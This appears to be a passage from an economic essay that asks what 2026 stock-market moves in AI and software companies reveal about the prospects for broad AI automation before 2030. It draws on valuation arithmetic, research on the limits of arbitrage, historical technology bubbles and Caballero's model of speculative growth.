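Automation could still raise profits faster than output, because it moves income from workers to owners. In the invented country, when AI took over the analysts' tasks and the analysts found new work, GDP rose by 14% but the owners' income rose by 36%, from $4 million to $5.44 million. This shift in income is the best reason to expect broad automation to lift share prices overall.

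Competition limits how much of the gain from AI its makers can keep. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices. If AI did a third of paid work for free and this raised US output by 25%, or roughly $8 trillion a year, a 2.2% share would be about $175 billion a year. AI companies might keep more than that while chips are scarce, and the estimate leaves out the ordinary return on data centres. But it is an average over half a century of inventions, and AI companies would have to do far better than average to keep even a tenth of the value.

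Economies can also grow without benefiting existing shareholders. In *Economic growth and equity returns* (2005), Jay Ritter compared 16 countries and found that shareholders tended to earn lower returns where income per person grew faster between 1900 and 2002. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if much of the growth came from new companies, or from expansion that existing companies funded by selling new shares. Until November 2026, for example, an investor in a stock-market index owned a stake in Anthropic only through companies that had invested in it.

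### Why prices jump while output creeps

In the first row of the table, payouts over the next three years account for only about 13% of the $100 price, and later payouts account for the rest. If investors lower their forecast of long-run growth in payouts from 2% to 1.5%, the price immediately falls to $91, even though the company's sales and staff have not changed. A half-point rise in the required return has the same effect.

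Output can't jump the way share prices can, so share prices could respond to broad automation years before GDP did. They could also respond to automation that never happens.

A small piece of news can move a share price a long way. In October 2026, Alphabet reported that its search revenue had grown by 12% instead of the 15% that analysts expected, a shortfall of about $1.7 billion for the quarter. Its shares lost about $482 billion of value in a day, according to International Business Times' *10 Reasons Alphabet Stock Has Crashed*. That is about 70 times what the shortfall would be over a full year, so investors must have changed their view of many later years, or of how much Alphabet would have to spend.

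### Why confident investors may hold back

If some investors are sure that AI will transform the economy by 2030, their buying should push share prices to reflect that belief, but several things can prevent this.

Investors who correctly expect broad AI automation before 2030 can still lose money if share prices fall first. Suppose someone buys a $100 share with $50 of their own and $50 borrowed. US brokers must generally ensure that a client's own stake is at least a quarter of the shares' value. If the price falls below about $67, the client must add cash or the broker will sell the shares. The chipmaker Nvidia fell by 46% between early October and 20 November 2026, according to Randewich, Valetkevitch and Carew (2026), in *AI tech rout prompts US investors to rush into value stocks*. Anyone who had bought its shares this way in early October would probably have lost them, even if they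 were right about AI automation.

Professional investors have a similar problem because they mostly manage other people's money. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that clients withdraw money after losses, which can force a fund to sell just when its bet looks most attractive.

Betting against companies that AI might replace is riskier still. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back more cheaply, so the loss has no upper limit if the price rises. Someone who shorted software shares at their low in April 2026 would have lost at least 35% by October.

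A bet on AI may also pay off when people are richer and value extra money less. Suppose a $1 bet pays $4 if AI makes everyone five times as rich, which has an even chance of happening. The average profit is $1. But with θ at 1, an extra dollar is worth only 20 cents to someone five times as rich, so the $4 is worth 80 cents, and an even chance of it is worth 40 cents. That is less than the bet costs, so even someone confident about AI could sensibly refuse it.

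Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might buy AI shares as insurance, accepting worse odds than other investors would because the payout would come when they were poorer. High AI share prices could therefore partly reflect fear of losing income, even if buyers don't expect fast growth for everyone.

### Five episodes from 2026

#### February: software companies

On 30 January Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Cowork, an AI agent for office work, including one that reviews legal documents. An index of software companies had fallen about 12% by 5 February, according to WTOP News' *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026). Later in February, IBM's shares fell 13% in a day, the most since 2000, after Anthropic said its Claude Code tool could modernise programs that run on IBM systems. Mint's *Anthropic’s AI tools spark tech stock meltdown* (2026) reports that the selling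 spread to insurance brokers, private lenders and property services. Robeco noted that investors had gone from worrying that AI was over-hyped to worrying that it could automate large parts of the economy.

This news was directly relevant to automation before 2030, since it concerned what work AI could do and which companies sold that work. Even so, investors had two different fears about software. Customers might use AI to write their own programs instead of buying them, or they might employ fewer people and so buy fewer licences, which are often sold per user. Only the second fear requires AI to replace workers outside the software industry.

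The shares then recovered. Sunil (2026), in *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, reports that the S&P 500 software index fell more than 26% from late January to its low in April, but by 6 October had reached its highest level since November 2025. Expected growth in the sector's 2026 profits had risen from 13.8% to 20.6%, which made expected profits for the year only about 6% higher. The index had risen by at least 35% from its low, so most of the recovery probably came from investors worrying less about later years. Part of it came from cybersecurity companies, some of which more than doubled in value as customers spent more on defending themselves.

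The recovery is evidence that AI did not displace software companies in 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2029. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, whom Sunil quotes, expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat.

Lenders became cautious about software companies nearly two years before share investors reacted. Credit Benchmark's measure of the companies' credit risk began to worsen noticeably in 2023, according to WTOP News. The measure pools the internal credit ratings of more than 40 financial institutions.

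#### Mid-October: debt and Anthropic's revenue

The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, fell by 5.5% in the week to 16 October. The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) attributes the fall to signs of slower revenue growth at Anthropic and falling prices for the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI. CoreWeave's shares fell by about 24% that week. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* reports that investors were also considering a valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, down from an original target of $2 trillion, and that high inflation figures had made an interest rate increase more likely.

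The inflation figures had no bearing on automation. Anthropic's revenue was relevant because it shows how much customers are using AI, although a slowdown at one company can mean that customers have moved to another. CoreWeave's debt was relevant because companies will build fewer data centres if lenders charge more to finance them, leaving less computing available in 2029.

#### Late October: Alphabet

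Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since the company went public in 2004. Investors learned that search growth was weak and that the company had spent $9.07 billion more than it took in during the quarter, instead of the $2.7 billion surplus they had expected, according to Gulf News' *Google-parent Alphabet ends down more than 12% on disappointing results*. Capital spending had more than doubled in a year, and Alphabet expected a significant increase in 2027.

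Much of the bad news was about who profits from AI. Alphabet said that searches in its AI Mode bring in less money than ordinary ones, as Business Standard's *Alphabet loses over $500 billion in market value* reports. But people evidently liked the AI answers, and Alphabet's cloud revenue, much of it from customers using AI, roughly doubled to $30.7 billion. The cloud figure was more relevant to forecasting automation by 2030 than the search earnings, and it beat analysts' expectations.

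The next day the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, fell another 2.9%. Amazon's shares fell even though its cloud growth had sped up, and Intel's fell 28.6% after a disappointing forecast, according to National Herald's *Nasdaq slides as tech earnings deepen doubts over AI spending returns*. Demand for computing remained strong, so investors seem to have doubted the profits from AI more than its usefulness.

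#### November: the largest fall

In the week to 20 November the Nasdaq 100 lost 10.4%, its worst week in more than six years, according to LB.ua's *Акції американських технологічних компаній упали після IPO Anthropic* (2026). Randewich and colleagues attribute the selling partly to expected increases in interest rates, which reduce the value of distant profits most. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares fell by 9.1% on their second day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also resigned over his personal conduct. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose by 30% on the day he returned. Nvidia is the most important AI chipmaker, but that rise therefore had almost nothing to do with how quickly AI would spread.

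Share prices reflect expected profits in later years, so they can fall even when growth in a past quarter is revised up. On 25 November BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth to 4.3%, but the Nasdaq fell by 0.6%. Shares in the memory-chip maker Micron fell by more than 4.5% the same day, although the company had already sold three-quarters of its planned output for 2027.

#### Early December: OpenAI's revenue

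AI shares fell again on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

OpenAI's flat revenue is the autumn's most worrying news for anyone who expects broad automation before 2030, which would need AI use to grow several-fold in three years. But the price of a given quality of AI has been falling by over 90% a year, so revenue can stay flat while use grows quickly, and some customers may have switched to rivals. Two months of revenue at one company is too little to tell which happened. A full year of flat combined revenue across all the large AI companies would be hard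 to reconcile with AI doing a third of paid work by the end of 2029.

### Bubbles that leave something behind

AI shares could be in a bubble, priced higher than later profits justify, even if AI goes on to transform the economy. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the rail network more than doubled to about 6,000 miles. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak, yet US labour productivity grew by roughly 3% a year from 2000 to 2004.

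Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explain in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) how a new technology's success can bring share prices down. While the technology is small, its failure would hurt few people, so investors don't ask for much extra return for the risk. Once the whole economy looks likely to adopt it, its risks affect everyone's income. Investors then require a higher return, and prices fall just as adoption accelerates. They find support for this in the spread of American railways before 1861 and of the internet after 1992.

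These precedents show only that a technology can last even if there is a crash. People remember the railways and the internet because both succeeded, so they are no guide to how often a crash leaves something useful behind.

Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* that excessive share prices can help create the gains from AI. In the model, AI equipment does work that people used to do, and income shifts to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. Their saving lowers the return that investors require, which makes a larger stock of capital worth keeping. The economy can therefore settle with either little AI equipment or a lot, and it stays at the low level if investors price shares correctly from the start.

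Over-optimism can leave the economy with a lasting increase in its stock of equipment. When investors value a data centre at $1.3 billion and building one costs $1 billion, companies build more. As returns disappoint, investors gradually lower their expectations. If companies have built enough by then, prices fall but the equipment is still worth keeping and replacing. Otherwise, prices fall further and the stock of equipment shrinks back to where it began.

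In an invented example of this race, investors start by expecting six extra percentage points of return a year. The boom continues only if they expect at least four points at first, and one point less for each year of building. In Caballero's formula, the expected extra return after *t* years is its starting value divided by (1 + *h* × *t*), where *h* is how fast investors learn. If *h* is 0.5, they still expect three points after two years, when only two are required, and after four years none are required. If *h* is 1.5, expectations fall below the required level after about six months and the boom collapses.

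Caballero's figures are illustrations rather than estimates of the real economy, so the model can't show whether a crash in late 2026 would come too early. It also assumes all capital wears out at the same rate. Railway lines last for decades, but servers wear out in about six years, so after a long slump mainly buildings and power connections would remain. In the model, wages never fall below their starting level even if the boom fails. That result would be less reliable in a real crash, when heavily indebted companies could default and lay people off.

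Share prices do affect investment, however. In June Alphabet sold about $84.75 billion of new shares, partly to pay for AI, and Anthropic's listing raised more than $93 billion for roughly a twentieth of the company. Even if the buyers paid too much, the money can still buy computing. But falling prices can make it harder to raise more. John Briggs of the bank Natixis told Bloomberg in October that investors whose AI bonds lose value will be less interested in buying new ones. A long sell-off could therefore delay broad automation by making data centres harder to pay for, even if investors were wrong to sell.

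### Which market evidence bears on growth

Some market movements would be better evidence about growth than others:

| What happens | What it would suggest about growth | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI company's shares rise or fall sharply | Very little | Rivals, debts, a change of management |
| All shares fall as investors expect higher interest rates | Very little | Inflation |
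| Shares fall in industries whose work AI can do, and their sales then shrink | AI is replacing that work, though output may not rise much | New competitors, weak demand |
| Contracts on company dividends in 2029 and 2030 rise much more than those for 2027 | Investors expect large profits before 2030 | More appetite for risk |
| Expected profits rise across ordinary industries that use AI | AI is cutting costs or raising output widely | Weaker competition, lower pay |
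| The whole market and long-term real yields rise together and stay high | Investors expect faster growth for a long time | Heavy borrowing during a boom in profits |

The fourth row refers to dividend futures, contracts whose value depends on the dividends that companies in an index pay in a particular year. They are useful here because an ordinary share price combines expected dividends from all future years in one number.

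By 4 December 2026 the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies, was up 6.6% for the year and the Nasdaq Composite was up 4.1%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq was still about 12% below its October record. These moves suggest that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy but had not given up on it either.

Companies outside technology held up better in the sell-off. On 20 November the median company in the S&P 500 was up almost 7% for the year, while the index, which gives the largest companies the most weight, was up only 2%. That pattern would fit a future in which AI's customers keep most of the gains. Randewich and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that nervous investors were moving their money into cheaper shares. Profits at retailers, insurers and manufacturers over the next year or two would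 help show which explanation is right.
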